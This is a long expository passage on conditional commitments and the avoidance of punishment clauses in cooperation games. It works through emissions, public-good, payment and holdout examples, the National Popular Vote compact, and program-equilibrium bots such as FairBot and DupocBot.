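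Threats would not secure the welfare maximum either, if the worst the other two countries can do is stop cutting emissions. Country 1 could then cut its own by 2 and get 2 − 1 = 1, which is more than the 0 it gets at the welfare maximum. The highest total that leaves country 1 with at least 1 is about 45.54. Compared with the best agreement in the restricted language, such a threat would add less than 0.7 to the total and take 4.5 from country 1. A payment would do better, because at the welfare maximum countries 2 and 3 together gain about 26.9 over the default and could pay country 1 the 5.5 it loses.

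### When the default is unclear

In both examples, each agent has one action that is best for it whatever the others do, which determines the default. The game of Chicken has no such action. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. If both swerve, each gets 3. If only one swerves, the one who swerves gets 1 and the other gets 4. If neither swerves, both get 0.

Each driver does better to go straight if the other swerves and to swerve if the other goes straight. The game therefore has two pure-strategy Nash equilibria, each with one driver swerving. Suppose Row usually goes straight. If both drivers swerved, the total payoff would rise from 5 to 6, but Row's would fall from 4 to 3. Column can't offer to swerve in return, since it already does. It could commit to swerve if Row swerves and to go straight otherwise, and Row would then swerve, since 3 is better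 than 0. But this commitment contains a punishment clause, because Row would get 0 for going straight instead of the 4 it gets by default.

Chicken also has an equilibrium in which each driver swerves with probability one half. Each driver then gets 2 on average, whichever action they pick. If this is the default, both drivers gain if they both swerve, so neither needs a threat. Each can promise to swerve if the other does and to choose at random otherwise. So even with the same payoffs, whether mutual swerving needs a punishment clause depends entirely on what the drivers would have done without an agreement.

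Oechssler does not require a default that is best whatever the others do. His definition of a dilemma game has two conditions:

- A higher contribution by one agent never makes another worse off.
- Some outcome is better than a Nash equilibrium in definite actions for everyone who cares about the others' contributions, and does not hurt anyone else.

A stag hunt can meet both conditions. In his example, two hunters get 8 each if both hunt stag and 4 each if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 6. Hunting stag always helps the other hunter, raising the other's payoff from 0 to 8 if the other hunts stag and from 4 to 6 if the other hunts hare. The hunters can therefore promise stag in return for stag, with hare as the default. Chicken meets the first condition but not the second, because neither of its pure-strategy equilibria can be improved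 for one driver without hurting the other.

### What counts as contributing more

The first of these conditions is needed because the no-harm and monotonicity rules both rely on ranking actions by how much they contribute. Someone has to decide that ranking, and an action labeled cooperative may not benefit the others.

Suppose two firms, Row and Column, both use technical standard B, which gives each a payoff of 2. If both switch to standard A, Row gets 3 and Column gets 1. If they use different standards, both get 0. If the language ranks A above B, choosing A counts as a contribution, and Row can commit to it whatever Column does. The commitment acts as a threat because Column would then get 0 by staying with B and 1 by switching. Column therefore switches and gets less than its default payoff of 2.

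This can't happen if a larger contribution never leaves the others worse off, whatever else anyone does. Theorem 1 depends on this condition. Standard A doesn't meet it, because Row's use of A helps Column only if Column also uses A.

Applying the test strictly can also exclude good agreements. Suppose both firms would get 3 from using A together. Both would like to switch, but neither could commit to A if the language allowed only actions that are harmless in every circumstance. Two firms could solve this by each promising to use A only if the other does. With three firms, two could still switch together and leave the third with an incompatible standard. A contract that lapses unless all three accept it would avoid that, but it would also let any one firm block the change.

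Some apparent problems with ranking are easier to fix. If an action harms others, as pollution does, the language can count avoiding it as the contribution. Oechssler and Heitzig also allow an agent to contribute in several ways at once, such as by cutting emissions and paying into a fund for adaptation. There is then no need to decide whether a larger cut with a smaller payment is more cooperative than a smaller cut with a larger payment.

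### Payments as something to withhold

Heitzig treats side payments as ordinary actions. A payment costs the payer and benefits the recipient, so it counts as a contribution, with paying nothing as the default. In one of his examples, street trees need water during a drought. Residents can water the trees themselves or pay a neighbour who might do it, and the mayor can subsidise the water.

If the commitment language includes payments, the river example becomes a standard case of conditional cooperation. The neighbour commits to pay 2 if the factory abates, and the factory commits to abate if the neighbour pays 2. If either backs out, the other returns to its default. Country 1 could likewise promise its full cut of 9 if the other two make their full cuts and together pay it at least 5.5.

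An agent can also promise a payment without asking for a commitment in return. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) studies a leader who commits to an action and to payments that depend on the outcome. If the leader plays a₁ and wants the follower to play a₂, the payment must cover the difference between the follower's best payoff against a₁ and its payoff from a₂. In the river example, the neighbour must pay the factory 4 − 3 = 1. The neighbour would then keep the whole gain, apart from any extra it pays to make the factory strictly prefer abatement.

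*Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) uses a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma to show that payments can also support cooperation. In this report's version, an agent gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator. If each agent promises the other slightly more than 2 for cooperating, neither gains by defecting. Both cooperate, the payments cancel out, and each gets 3.

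In the restricted language without payments, it was an equilibrium for both agents to offer nothing. Adding payments removes this equilibrium because it gives agents a reason to make the first offer. If Column has offered nothing, Row can offer Column 1.5 for cooperating and then defect. Column cooperates because it gets 1.5 instead of 1, and Row gets 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 instead of 1.

*A Solution to the Problem of Externalities When Agents Are Well-Informed* (Varian, 1994) describes a family of two-stage compensation mechanisms that lead to efficient outcomes in certain Prisoner's Dilemmas and many other settings. *Preplay contracting in the Prisoners' Dilemma* (Andreoni and Varian, 1999) tested one with people who, before playing, could each offer to pay the other for cooperating. It reports an "encouraging level of support" for the mechanism, along with some evidence that tastes for cooperation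 and equity also mattered. Some people may therefore have cooperated because they wanted to or thought it fair, which makes it harder to tell how much the payments mattered.

### When a promise to pay works as a threat

Jackson and Wilkie (2000) show in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* that agents who can make binding offers of payment before a game do not always reach efficient outcomes, even if contracts cost nothing and the agents know all the payoffs.

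Geffner and colleagues illustrate the problem with another version of Chicken. If both drivers swerve, both get 0, and if neither does, both get −10. If only Row swerves, Row gets 1 and Column gets 2, which is the highest total. If only Column swerves, Row gets 2 and Column gets 0. Row commits to pay Column 20 if Row swerves and Column goes straight, which would leave Row with −19. Going straight is now better for Row whatever Column does, so Column swerves and Row gets 2 without paying anything.

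Like the bet made by Schelling's house buyer, Row's promise makes a concession too expensive. The promise hurts Column by changing Row's incentives. Yet a rule requiring only that each payment benefit its recipient would allow it, because Column would be delighted to receive 20.

A language could prevent this by making each payment depend only on what the recipient does. If Row had to pay 20 whenever Column went straight, Row would get −19 by swerving and −30 by going straight, so it would still swerve. The payments in the river example and the Prisoner's Dilemma already have this form.

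Sauerberg and Oesterheld use the following game to show that a leader may need to commit to both a payment and a harmful action. The leader chooses the column, the follower chooses the row, and the leader's payoff comes first.

| | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Left | −1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Middle | −1, −2 | 0, 2 |
| Right | −1, 0 | 0, 1 |

The leader prefers Bottom whatever the follower does, so by default the outcome is Bottom and Middle, which gives the leader 0 and the follower 2. The leader can instead commit to play Top a third of the time and Bottom otherwise, and to pay the follower 1 if the outcome is Bottom and Left. The follower now expects ⅔ from every action. If it breaks the tie in the leader's favour, it chooses Left and the leader expects ⅓. Despite the promised payment, the follower has lost two thirds of its default payoff, and the total has fallen from 2 to 1.

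The no-harm rule excludes this package because Top is never better for the follower than Bottom and is often worse. If the leader has to play Bottom, it must pay 2 to make the follower choose Left. That payment would use up the leader's entire gain, so the leader has no reason to depart from the default. Payments are therefore a safe addition to the restricted language only if the limits on other actions stay in place.

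Geffner and colleagues propose a different safeguard. Agents promise payments over several rounds, with a cap on what each can promise per round, and the process continues only if everyone agrees. In one of their examples, two agents get 0 each by default. A joint project would give the first agent 10 and the second −3, and if only one agent takes part, both get −2. The first agent promises 1 per round for six rounds, which makes the project worth 4 to the first agent and 3 to the second. If either departs from this plan, the process ends and both return to the default. The cap prevents a single round of promises from changing the game enough to make returning to the default irrational.

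Geffner and colleagues prove that this procedure works for any finite game, apart from some degenerate cases. It lets agents reach any division of the highest total payoff that leaves everyone better off than in a given Nash equilibrium. A simpler safeguard would let any agent cancel all the promises before play begins. Geffner and colleagues consider this unrealistic because it lets one agent void another's binding contract. The objection is weaker for a purpose-built commitment device, which could treat every promise as provisional until everyone has accepted.

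### Who should pay?

Payments require something that one agent can transfer and the other values. The neighbour's 5 points might be better health, and it may not have the money to pay even the minimum of 1. The parties must also be able to verify whether the factory has abated. However, *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* argues that contracts which only transfer rewards can be easier to specify and enforce than contracts that prescribe actions. An agent contracting over joint actions may have to say in advance which agreements it would accept in every possible situation.

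Paying for cooperation also raises a question of fairness. If the neighbour pays for abatement, the factory gets at least 4, compared with 3 if it had stopped polluting without payment. In the first version of Chicken, the driver who usually goes straight would have to receive between 1 and 2 for swerving. With a payment of 1.5, that driver gets 4.5 and the other gets 1.5. A threat to go straight would have given both 3.

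The economist Ronald Coase discussed a similar case in which a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's land. He argued that the outcome is efficient even if the law allows the cattle to trespass, because the farmer would then pay the rancher to restrain them (as described in Charness, Frechette and Qin, 2005). This result, the Coase theorem, assumes clear property rights, full information and no bargaining costs. It concerns the amount of damage and does not imply that the farmer is equally well off under either law.

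Varian's compensation mechanism makes the difference easy to calculate. Suppose a factory earns 8x − x² from x units of pollution, which cause its neighbour x² in damage. Left alone, the factory chooses 4 units, though their combined payoff would be highest at 2. Under the mechanism, the factory and the neighbour each announce a price per unit. The factory pays the price the neighbour announced, and the neighbour receives the price the factory announced. The factory also pays a small penalty if the prices differ, so it tries to match the neighbour's.

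If the neighbour receives more per unit of pollution than the damage it suffers from an extra unit, it wants more pollution and lowers the price the factory pays. If it receives less, it raises that price. The announcements are in equilibrium only when both prices equal the damage from an extra unit, here a price of 4 with 2 units of pollution. The same price also works if the neighbour instead pays the factory for each unit of pollution below 4.

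| | Pollution | Factory's payoff | Neighbour's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 4 | 16 | −16 |
| Factory pays for each unit | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Neighbour pays for each unit avoided | 2 | 20 | −12 |

Pollution falls by half whether the factory or the neighbour pays, but the factory is 16 points better off if the neighbour pays. If the default is unlimited pollution, a factory that can refuse to take part would accept only that arrangement. The restricted language then protects the factory's position as firmly as it would protect an innocent party's. A law against pollution could change the default, but it would have to rely on penalties that the factory had not agreed to. If victims pay for relief, some agents may also create harm in order to be paid to stop.

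## What changes with more than two agents?

With two agents, withholding cooperation hurts the agent that refused to cooperate. In a larger group, withholding can't single out the agent that refused. If one agent breaks an agreement to provide a public good and the others all return to their defaults, the agents that kept their word lose too.

### One refusal among four

The two-contributor example is the smallest case of a game that Heitzig describes for any number of agents. Each agent's payoff is the sum of all contributions minus qᵢ²/2, where qᵢ is its own contribution. With four agents, each contributes 1 by default and gets 4 − ½ = 3.5. Each unit contributed now benefits four agents, so the total payoff is highest when each contributes 4, which gives everyone 16 − 8 = 8.

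Suppose each agent promises to contribute 4 if the other three do, and 1 otherwise. If the fourth agent refuses, everyone gets 3.5, which is 4.5 less than if it joined. The fourth should therefore join if the others would keep to their promises. But the other three could do better by going ahead without it and contributing 3 each, which is best for the three of them together. Each would get 10 − 4.5 = 5.5, while the fourth, still contributing 1, would get 10 − 0.5 = 9.5.

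| Agents cooperating | Each of them contributes | Payoff of each cooperating agent | Payoff of each outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3.5 |
| Two | 2 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Three | 3 | 5.5 | 9.5 |
| Four | 4 | 8 | – |

The agreement among all four therefore holds only if the fourth believes that the other three won't proceed without it. With two contributors, the fall-back needed no enforcement. Here each of the three would still choose its default if it acted separately, but together they would rather have 5.5 than 3.5. The three therefore have to give up the option of proceeding without the fourth in advance, and the fourth has to know that they have.

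A flexible commitment language makes this harder. Each of the three could promise to contribute 4 if all the others do, and 3 if only two of them do. This protects the three if the fourth agent refuses, but it also gives the fourth a reason to refuse. The restricted language allows this promise because it satisfies the no-harm and monotonicity rules.

Adding more agents doesn't help if those who remain always choose what is best for themselves after someone leaves. A member of a group of three cooperating agents gets the same by staying as by leaving, and a member of any larger group gains by leaving. With ten agents, for example, three might cooperate and get 11.5 each while the other seven get 15.5 each. If all ten cooperated, each would get 50.

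Unlike withholding cooperation, a penalty can target a single agent. Suppose the three cooperate and fine the fourth 2 for staying out. The fourth then gets 7.5, less than the 8 it would get by joining. That is still well above its default payoff of 3.5, so the fine doesn't count as a punishment clause. But the no-harm rule forbids the fine because it leaves the fourth worse off than no fine would. A more permissive language could allow fines that take back no more than an outsider has gained from the others' cooperation. Its device would need the agents' payoffs, though, whereas the no-harm rule requires only a ranking of their actions.

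Cooperating agents can target their withholding at those who don't cooperate if, like a club, they can exclude outsiders from the benefits. Even this may not make cooperation efficient. *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) gives examples in which every equilibrium is inefficient because some agents do better by staying out until the others have provided the good, then negotiating for access.

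### Deciding whether to take part

Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argue that the theorem leaves out the first step of a voluntary agreement, in which each agent decides separately whether to take part. Only those who take part then bargain. In their public-goods model, the outcomes range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, and even very small transaction costs can upset the efficient equilibrium.

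In *Confining the Coase Theorem*, Paltseva and Ellingsen model contract negotiations and find that all the equilibria they consider are efficient when there are two agents. With more than two agents and voluntary participation, there are situations in which all of these equilibria are inefficient.

For example, suppose a good costs 6 and is worth 4 to each of four agents. Those who attend a meeting buy it and split the cost equally. If only one attends, the good is not bought, because that agent would not pay 6 for it. If exactly two attend, each gains 1 and each absent agent gains 4. This is an equilibrium, because either of the two would get nothing by staying away, and it is efficient. But each agent would rather be one of those who stay away.

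If nothing determines who should go, the agents may all decide at random whether to attend. In the equilibrium where they all use the same odds, each attends about 31% of the time, and they buy the good only 37% of the time. With eight agents, this falls to about 26%, even though the good is worth twice as much in total. Healy (2007) summarises two general results. Saijo and Yamato found that participation drops as the number of agents grows, and Dixit and Olson found that the probability of an efficient outcome drops when agents randomise.

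Conditional commitments can solve the problem if agents make them before they know who else will take part. If each of the four promises to pay 1.5 provided that the other three do, an agent gets 2.5 by joining and nothing by refusing. In Dixit and Olson's model, however, those who turn up can still bargain over what to do, so an agent that stays away can hope they will go ahead without it.

The order of commitments matters for the same reason. In the public-good game, if three agents irrevocably make their cooperation conditional on the fourth's, they can expect it to join. If the fourth first binds itself to contribute only 1, the others have to choose between payoffs of 5.5 and 3.5, and they will probably go ahead without it. The restricted language allows both kinds of commitment, so agents have a reason to commit first. Dixit and Olson outline a form of coercion that would restore efficiency,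 but it isn't available in a language without punishment clauses.

### Agreements that no group can improve on

In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its commitment alone. A strong Nash equilibrium also requires that no group of agents can all gain by changing their commitments together. Suppose each of the four agents promises to contribute 3 if the others do. They get 7.5 each, and none of them can do better alone, but they could all promise 4 instead and get 8 each. The first set of promises is therefore a Nash equilibrium but not a strong one.

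An outcome is in the core if no group could make all its members better off by choosing its own contributions while everyone else returned to the default. Heitzig's Theorem 2 shows that a combination of contributions is in the core exactly when it is the outcome of some strong Nash equilibrium in commitments under his mechanism.

The proof resembles that of Theorem 1. If an outcome is not in the core, some group can do better even if everyone else contributes only the default. Its members can then promise each other the contributions that achieve this, with no conditions on anyone outside the group. The outsiders will contribute at least their defaults, and anything more only helps the group. All its members gain, so the original commitments were not a strong equilibrium.

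Now take an outcome in the core, and let every agent promise its part on condition that all the others do theirs. If a group changes its commitments, there are again two possibilities:

- Every member still offers at least its original contribution. The agents outside the group then contribute exactly what they did before, and they lose nothing from any increase by the group. If all the members gained, the new outcome would be a Pareto improvement, but the original outcome was already efficient.
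- Some member offers less. The conditions set by everyone outside the group fail, and they return to their defaults. The group is now acting alone, and by the definition of the core its members cannot all gain.

(In cases with ties, the exact result needs a slightly stricter version of both concepts, which also counts a change that benefits some members and leaves the rest of the group no worse off.)

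Theorem 2 excludes many agreements that Theorem 1 allows. Suppose three of the four agents contribute 5 each and the fourth contributes 2.5. The three get 17.5 − 12.5 = 5 each, and the fourth gets about 14.4. All four get more than the default payoff of 3.5, and the outcome is Pareto-efficient. But the three could get 5.5 each by leaving out the fourth, so the outcome is not in the core. A reluctant agent can still negotiate a favourable deal, but the deal has to leave the others at least as well off as they would be without that agent.

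Full cooperation is in the core, even though the fourth agent would get 9.5 if the other three went ahead without it. This is because the core is defined so that everyone outside a deviating group returns to the default. A strong equilibrium is secure against agents who deviate together, but the other agents' commitments are held fixed, so the definition leaves out whether the three would make a new agreement after the fourth refused. Theorem 2 therefore solves the problem of wasteful agreements but not the participation problem.

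Heitzig warns that the core can be empty. His Lemma A1 shows that it is non-empty when each agent's payoff is a benefit minus the cost of its own contribution, provided the benefit meets two conditions. It must depend on a weighted sum of everyone's contributions, and each extra unit must be worth at least as much as the one before. The costs can take any form. The four-agent game and the three-country climate example both qualify, because every unit there has the same value. Heitzig also shows that the core is non-empty for identical firms that agree to restrict output in a standard model of competition.

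The proof of the lemma adds up the payoffs of a group's members, so it proves that the core is non-empty only for agents who can transfer payoffs to each other. A more general guarantee follows from his Theorem 3, in which the agents take turns. Each agent picks its favourite outcome among those that earlier agents have offered to accept, with later agents at their defaults. It then offers to accept any outcome that is at least as good for itself. Once everyone has had a turn, the result is in the core. This works whenever each agent has a favourite to pick, as it will if payoffs are continuous and contributions have an upper limit. An empty core should therefore be rare in the games that the mechanism is designed for.

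In some other games, agents can keep replacing one agreement with another without end. Suppose three agents divide 12 points by majority vote. If each gets 4, two of them can agree to take 6 each. The third can then offer one of the two 7 and keep 5, and the agent left out can make a new offer in turn. This can happen because a pair can take points from the third agent, whereas extra contributions in Heitzig's games never hurt anyone.

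If the core is empty, there is no strong equilibrium. The agents can still sustain the agreements that Theorem 1 allows, but for every such agreement, some group of agents would gain by replacing it. Whether an agreement lasts then depends on whether the members of such a group can find each other and change their commitments in time.

### How different designs treat a holdout

When commitments take effect only if every agent joins, each agent has the strongest reason to join, because one refusal cancels all the commitments. But an agent might still refuse by mistake or out of spite. The climate proposal *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* lists the refusal of a beneficial offer as a failure it does not address.

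**Thresholds on totals.** Under that proposal, states set conditions on global totals, partly because these are simpler than conditions on each country's actions and easier to meet, since one country can make up for another's shortfall. In its example, country A offers to cut emissions by 1 unit for every 2 units cut worldwide, up to 10 units. Countries B, C and D each offer to cut 8 units if the worldwide cut is at least 30. Together, the four countries cut 34 units.

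If D stays out, the most the others can reach is 26, so B and C withdraw and A has nothing to match. The condition sets only a total, but each of the four countries can still block the agreement. With a threshold of 24, the other three would go ahead without D, and D would benefit from their cuts without making any itself. A lower threshold makes the agreement more robust but staying out more tempting.

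**Matching rates.** In a mechanism Guttman proposed in 1978, agents first announce the rates at which they will match each other's contributions and then decide how much to give. Suppose that for every unit one of the four agents gives, each of the others adds one. Each unit given then raises the total by 4, and the agents keep giving until each contributes 4.

If the fourth agent refuses to match the others, they still match what it gives. Each unit it gives raises the total by 4, so it contributes 4 anyway. It gains from refusing only if it can also bind itself to contribute no more than 1. The other three then still contribute 3 each, because the other two each match any unit that one of them gives, and the fourth gets 9.5.

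Gerber and Wichardt proposed in 2009 that agents pay a deposit before contributing and get it back once they have contributed their share. If anyone fails to pay the deposit, everyone who paid gets it back and the agents play the game without an agreement. Heitzig treats this as a version of his mechanism in which the only available commitment is to contribute the optimal amount if everyone else does. In the four-agent game, an agent gets 8 if everyone contributes 4, but could get 13 − 0.5 = 12.5 by contributing 1 while the others contribute 4, so the deposit has to be more than 12.5 − 8 = 4.5. The deposit is not a punishment clause, because only an agent that has accepted the arrangement can lose it.

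MacKay and his co-authors argue that climate negotiators should seek a single commitment for all countries, such as a common carbon price. One way to set it is to have each agent name a level and bind everyone to the lowest. In the four-agent game, an agent that names 2 instead of 4 brings everyone down to 2 and gets 6 instead of 8. An agent has no reason to name less than the common level it likes best, because the others will do exactly as much as it does.

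A common commitment works less well when agents differ, as they often do. In the three-country climate example, the countries' preferred common cuts are 6, 4.5 and 9, so all three would cut 4.5, the lowest of the three. This achieves about 69% of the possible gain in total welfare. If the cuts could differ, the best agreement that country 1 would accept would achieve 97%.

The table shows what happens in the four-agent game if three agents use each design and the fourth contributes only 1.

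| Design | Each of the three contributes | Payoff of each of the three | Holdout's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing condition | 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Contribute 4 if the others' total is at least 12 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Contribute 3 if the others' total is at least 7 | 3 | 5.5 | 9.5 |
| One-for-one matching | 3 | 5.5 | 9.5 |
| Deposits | 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Common commitment at the lowest level named | 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

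None of these designs both protects the three and makes holding out unattractive. A fine on the holdout could do both, but the no-harm rule forbids it.

### If only one side can commit

*Commitment and Matching Contributions to Public Goods* (Boadway, Song and Tremblay, 2006) demonstrates another weakness of matching with two countries, Rome and Greece. Suppose each has 12 to divide between private consumption and a public good, and its payoff is its private consumption multiplied by the total amount of the public good. With no commitments, each contributes 4, keeps 8 and gets a payoff of 8 × 8 = 64. The table applies the paper's formulas to this case.

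| Arrangement | Rome contributes | Greece contributes | Rome's payoff | Greece's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commitments | 4 | 4 | 64 | 64 |
| Both offer to match | 6 | 6 | 72 | 72 |
| Only Rome offers to match | 3 | 6 | 81 | 54 |
| Rome sets a threshold, with the default as fall-back | 5.33 | 6.67 | 80 | 64 |
| Rome sets a threshold, with zero as fall-back | 3 | 9 | 108 | 36 |

If only Rome can commit, it offers to add half a unit for every unit from Greece. Greece raises its contribution to 6, and Rome stops giving anything beyond the matching payments. Rome's total contribution falls from 4 to 3, and Greece is worse off than if Rome had made no offer. This can't happen in the games Heitzig studies, where an agent's best contribution doesn't depend on what the others give. In other games, the restricted language would have to require matching payments to come on top of the default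 contribution.

Rome could instead promise a fixed contribution if Greece reaches a threshold. This produces the efficient amount of the public good, 12, whichever fall-back Rome uses when Greece falls short. If Rome falls back on the default, Greece is as well off as with no commitments. If Rome can bind itself to contribute nothing, it can demand much more from Greece, which moves 28 points from Greece to Rome without changing the total payoff.

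Boadway and colleagues note that the threshold offer also works with many countries. If one country makes its contribution depend on the total from all the others, there is an equilibrium in which everyone contributes an efficient amount. But the commitments have to cover enough of the countries' contributions. Suppose two countries contribute to two public goods in turn, and one of them can commit only on the first. Neither matching nor a threshold helps that country as long as both contribute to the second good, because they adjust those contributions in a way that cancels any gain on the first.

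### The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact

The American compact on presidential elections takes effect only when its members' combined electoral votes reach a threshold. The threshold is a majority, currently 270 of 538, held by states that have enacted the compact in substantially the same form (New York State Senate, *Adoption and text of compact*). Virginia was the latest to join, in April 2026 (Lopez 2026, *Virginia joins a national effort*). In November 2026, the members were 18 states and the District of Columbia, with a total of 222 votes (NPR 2026, *An effort to circumvent the Electoral College may be within reach*). All 18 states were led by Democrats.

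Joining early costs a state little, because nothing changes until the compact reaches the threshold. Once it does, a state outside the compact can't stop it from working. The members add up the popular vote from every state, including those that have not joined, and their own electors are enough to decide the election. A non-member that relied on its status as a battleground loses its special influence anyway, so it doesn't enjoy the free ride that the fourth agent gets in the public-good game. (Some non-members may prefer the present system, which raises the separate problem of harm to outsiders.)

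A state whose membership would complete the majority, by contrast, can preserve the existing system by refusing to join. NPR reports that Democrats will fully control five more states in 2027: Arizona, Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. Together they have 61 electoral votes, and the compact needs 48 more to reach 270. If all but Pennsylvania joined, the compact would have 264 votes, and if all but Michigan joined, it would have 268. Either state can therefore block the compact unless a state outside these five joins. All five are battlegrounds, and their leaders may not want to give up that influence or be the ones to change how the country elects its president. The governors or incoming governors of Pennsylvania and Nevada have said they are open to signing.

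The compact also limits withdrawal when it would be most tempting. A state can normally leave, and if this takes the members' electoral votes below a majority by 20 July of an election year, the compact doesn't govern that election. But a withdrawal in the last six months of a presidential term takes effect only after the next president or vice president has qualified for office, so a state can't withdraw in time to avoid a result it dislikes. It is less certain that courts would enforce this limit, since some legal scholars think the compact may need the consent of Congress.

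## Can source-code agents be limited to conditional cooperation?

The devices that Kalai and colleagues describe respond to each other's commitments, and computer programs can do the same if they can read each other's code. In a program game, each agent submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the others' code and outputs an action, and these actions determine the payoffs. A set of programs is a program equilibrium if no agent would gain by changing only its own program.

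Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium in 2004 and proved a folk theorem for it. As Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer explain in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), an agent's equilibrium payoff can again be as low as its minimax payoff. Unrestricted programs therefore allow the same extortion as other commitment devices, though the best-known programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma are much milder.

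### Cooperating only with an exact copy

Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. *Program Equilibrium*, by van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, discusses it in a game with the same payoffs as the Prisoner's Dilemma used here. If Column submits this program, Row gets 3 by submitting the same text and at most 1 by submitting anything else, so two copies of it form an equilibrium.

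When the texts differ, the program takes the default action, which is to withhold cooperation. Replacing "defect" with "attack" in the last line would turn that line into a punishment clause, and two copies of the program would still be in equilibrium.

The program's weakness is that it treats irrelevant differences as refusals to cooperate. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, a 2016 paper on programs with limited computing power, points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect. Two agents who both want to cooperate would therefore have to agree on the program's exact text beforehand.

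### Cooperating if there is a proof

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) study FairBot, a program that bases its choice on the other program's behaviour instead of its text. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The proofs use Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, which can express facts about programs by representing them as numbers.

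Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, even though each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. They do so because of Löb's theorem, which states that if a system like Peano Arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P.

The theorem's proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Suppose the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true".

1. Construct a sentence Q that is equivalent to "if Q is provable, then P is true".
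2. Suppose Q is provable. The system can then prove "if Q is provable, then P is true", since this is what Q amounts to. It can also prove that Q is provable, by checking the proof. Together these give a proof of P.
3. So if Q is provable, P is provable. By the starting assumption, P is then true.
4. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it can prove "if Q is provable, then P is true". But this is equivalent to Q, so the system has proved Q.
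5. The system can check that proof too, and it follows that P is true.

*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, explains that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which P is a contradiction. A system that could prove "no contradiction is provable" could also prove a contradiction.

To apply Löb's theorem to two FairBots, let P be "both programs cooperate". If P had a proof, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates, and would cooperate. The system can therefore prove "if P is provable, then P is true". By the theorem, it can then prove P, so both programs find the proof they need.

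The two programs do not need the same text, or even the same programming language, to cooperate. Barasz and colleagues show that they can also use different proof systems, within limits. A FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided its proof system proves only true statements. If it finds no proof that the other program will cooperate, it defects, so it too relies on withholding cooperation.

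FairBot as described can search through infinitely many proofs, but a real program has to stop eventually. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a version that stops after checking every proof of up to k characters. They call it DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and others call it DupocBot. Using a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, they show that two copies cooperate once k is large enough.

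If k is too small, DupocBot withholds cooperation from agents that would have cooperated. With a limit of ten characters, for example, it can't prove that even a program that always cooperates will cooperate, so it defects against that program.

### A small change of wording

Critch and colleagues also define a mirror image, CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Two copies of CupodBot both defect when k is large, even though each cooperates by default. The argument is the same as before, except that P now stands for "both programs defect". A proof of P would make both programs defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

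*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) solved the open problem of what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, for a particular proof system. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout any proof in that system gives another valid proof of the same length. The same swap turns each program into the other, so they must take opposite actions when they meet. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the value of k.

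In the running example, DupocBot gets 5 and CupodBot gets 0. Neither program contains a punishment clause, and DupocBot doesn't look for agents to exploit. It defects because it finds no proof that CupodBot will cooperate, even though CupodBot does. The agent that submitted CupodBot could have secured 1 by submitting a program that always defects. The floor from the no-harm rule therefore still holds, but only for agents that use it.

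The argument depends on a proof system that treats the two actions alike. Duclaux and colleagues built theirs that way by including an axiom that the actions stand for the numbers 0 and 1, without specifying which is which. The outcome could be different in a system where proofs about one action were shorter than proofs about the other.

They also translated the theory into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The formalisation has about 159,000 lines, most of them written by AI agents over about two months. A reader who trusts Lean and the logic library it builds on has to check only ten definitions to know what the theorems mean. Twelve programs make 78 pairings, counting each program against itself, and the formalisation settles 69. The other nine depend on whether a program can prove, within its own length limit, that another program's search will find nothing,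 which is an open question in logic.

### Cooperating after a simulation

Proofs are of little use if the other program is too opaque to reason about. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a large neural network, which an agent might be able to run even if the agent can't prove anything about it. But if two programs simply simulate each other, neither finishes.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program acts against it and copies that action. When two copies of the program meet, each simulation may start another, but each run has a probability ε of cooperating immediately and ending the chain. If ε is 5%, a chain contains 20 runs on average. The last run cooperates, the one before copies it, and so on back to the start, so both programs always cooperate.

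The small chance of cooperating outright makes the program slightly exploitable. If ε is 5%, an opponent that always defects gets 5 one time in twenty and 1 otherwise. Its average is 1.2, still much less than the 3 it would get by cooperating.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program that copies the other program's action behaves the same as one that cooperates if the other cooperates and defects otherwise. The two differ in the three-action game, where the copying program answers an attack with an attack. This leaves the attacker with −3 instead of −1 and breaks the no-harm rule. The program that can only cooperate or defect never does more than withhold cooperation, and it still cooperates with itself.

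With three agents, if each program simulates both of the others, every simulation starts almost two more on average, and the number of simulations grows exponentially. Cooper and colleagues solve this problem by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many levels of simulation to run.

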